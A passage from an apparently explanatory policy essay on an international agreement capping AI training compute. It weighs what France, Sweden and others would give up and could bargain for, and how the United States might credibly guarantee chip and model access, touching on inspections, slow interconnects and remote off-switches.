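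The United States would give up far more than any of these countries. Its labs had already trained models with about 50 times as many operations as a 10²⁵ limit would allow, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the country would give up its lead in AI under their agreement. Lost cloud revenue would be small by comparison. The French lab could still use about half of its planned computing within the limit, so the operator would lose about half the rent, around $20 million, or less if it found another customer. Sweden would lose some electricity sales and tax revenue.

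### What a promise is worth if another state has a veto

An American negotiator might tell France that its promise is worth little, because the United States can already stop a French lab that depends on American machines. There is some sense in this. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the French lab would pass the limit during the next ten years if nobody stopped it, and that the United States could prevent three-quarters of such attempts by itself. The remaining risk is:

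0.60 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.15

A reliable French promise would then remove 15 percentage points of risk instead of 60. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any promise that duplicates another state's veto. France also gives up less by signing if the United States would have stopped most of the runs anyway, so offering France little in return is not necessarily unfair.

France's best reply is that the veto may not last. If the lab bought enough of its own chips to leave the United States able to prevent only a quarter of attempts, the remaining risk would be 45 percent, and the same promise would be worth three times as much. Mistral is already moving in this direction. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last for decades if necessary, but they expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. A price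 based on the lab's dependence today would be too low for most of the agreement's life.

The United States would keep some influence over such a lab through Nvidia's deliveries, but that influence matters less for an agreement than for competition. A lab that can't buy new chips soon falls behind commercially, yet it can still use its old ones to break a fixed limit for as long as they work. Those chips may even become more dangerous as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10²⁵ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁶ today. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

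France's consent is valuable to the United States even while the United States can veto a French lab's run by cutting off its rented chips. Each cutoff would risk a dispute with an ally and lost sales for American cloud companies, and France could avoid both by stopping the lab itself. France can also do things that the United States cannot do from abroad, such as admitting inspectors to French data centres, prosecuting managers who lie about a run, and adding up a lab's work across all its providers. This help matters because the United States cannot veto a run it doesn't know about.

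A state also has a reason to resist limits that others impose without giving it a say. In 1966 the United States blocked the export of a Control Data 6600, then the world's fastest computer, to France's nuclear weapons programme. The same year France launched the Plan Calcul, an effort to build a French computer industry, which also had other causes, including an American company's purchase of the French computer maker Bull. The refusal strengthened France's wish for independence and did not stop it from testing a hydrogen bomb in 1968. Independence in computers proved much harder to achieve, and the Plan Calcul never produced a lasting rival to IBM.

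France could react in the same way to an agreement that let American and Chinese inspectors refuse Mistral's training runs while France had no vote. It might subsidise data centres outside the agreement, or welcome labs that wanted to avoid it. Giving France a seat on the Executive Council would reduce the other members' freedom of action, but they might give up less that way than by offering France computing power to stay in.

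### Who should receive inducements

If an agreement rewarded states only for what they could develop alone, it would encourage them to build more before they signed. France, for example, would have a reason to finish the campus at Fouju before negotiating. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, based many of its limits on consumption in 1986, the year before countries signed it. An AI agreement could likewise measure each state's capacity on a date before the talks began. But an early date would favour states that were already ahead, above all the United States.

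Inducements make more sense for states whose refusal would open a gap. France and India qualify because their labs can train on machines that domestic companies run, and Japan will too if Noetra operates its planned chips. Sweden may have no lab near the limit, but it qualifies because foreign labs and operators could use its territory. The Netherlands has a separate claim because MIRI's draft would require both the United States and China to consent to any transfer of chip-making equipment, giving them a say over much of ASML's business.

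States whose labs depend entirely on American operators have less to bargain with, but offering them nothing would be short-sighted. Giving such a state dependable access to AI now is probably easier than persuading it to stop after it has spent billions on its own data centres. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons similarly agree not to acquire them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

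Scher and colleagues suggest security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as inducements to join their coalition. Members could also keep and buy AI chips under supervision, while sales to outsiders would normally be forbidden. Mistral can already buy Nvidia's chips, so France would be signing partly to avoid losing that access. A country that now struggles to get chips could gain more.

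### Whether the United States can promise access

The obvious inducements the United States could offer are guaranteed time on American clouds and guaranteed access to American models. Either promise would be hard to believe after its June 2026 order to Anthropic, which it reserved the right to repeat. A French negotiator would have to assume that a later administration might cut off access despite a guarantee.

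A law could make the promise more credible. According to Parekh, Amodei wants any power to block models to be subject to a defined administrative process, so that officials can't make what he calls arbitrary, secretive decisions. If Congress required notice, published reasons and a hearing before the government cut off a treaty partner, an order like the one in June would be harder to issue. But Congress would probably leave an exception for emergencies, and the Commerce Department believed it faced one in June.

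France would be safer if it received something the United States could not take back. American companies could deliver chips to a French operator, along with the weights of a model the operator could run without any connection to the United States. At about $60,000 a chip, the rate implied by Mistral's bank loan, 10,000 chips would cost $600 million. Mistral Large 3 runs on eight H100s, so 10,000 chips could run at least 1,250 copies of a model its size.

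But the same chips could also train a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues describe a partial solution, which is to link the chips with cables fast enough for serving but too slow for training. This works because training with current methods needs much faster connections between chips than serving does. Inspectors would have to check that nobody replaced the cables, and the solution would stop working if researchers found a way to train large models over slow connections. MIRI's draft would restrict research into distributed training methods that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities.

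The draft would also allow chips with a remote off-switch, which the Executive Council could use if it could not verify that a country was complying. The council's decisions require consensus, so the United States presumably could not use the switch without China's agreement. This requirement would protect France from another sudden American order better than an ordinary cloud contract does. But France would have to accept that Washington and Beijing could together turn off machines in its own data centres, and without a seat on the council, it would have no vote to stop them.
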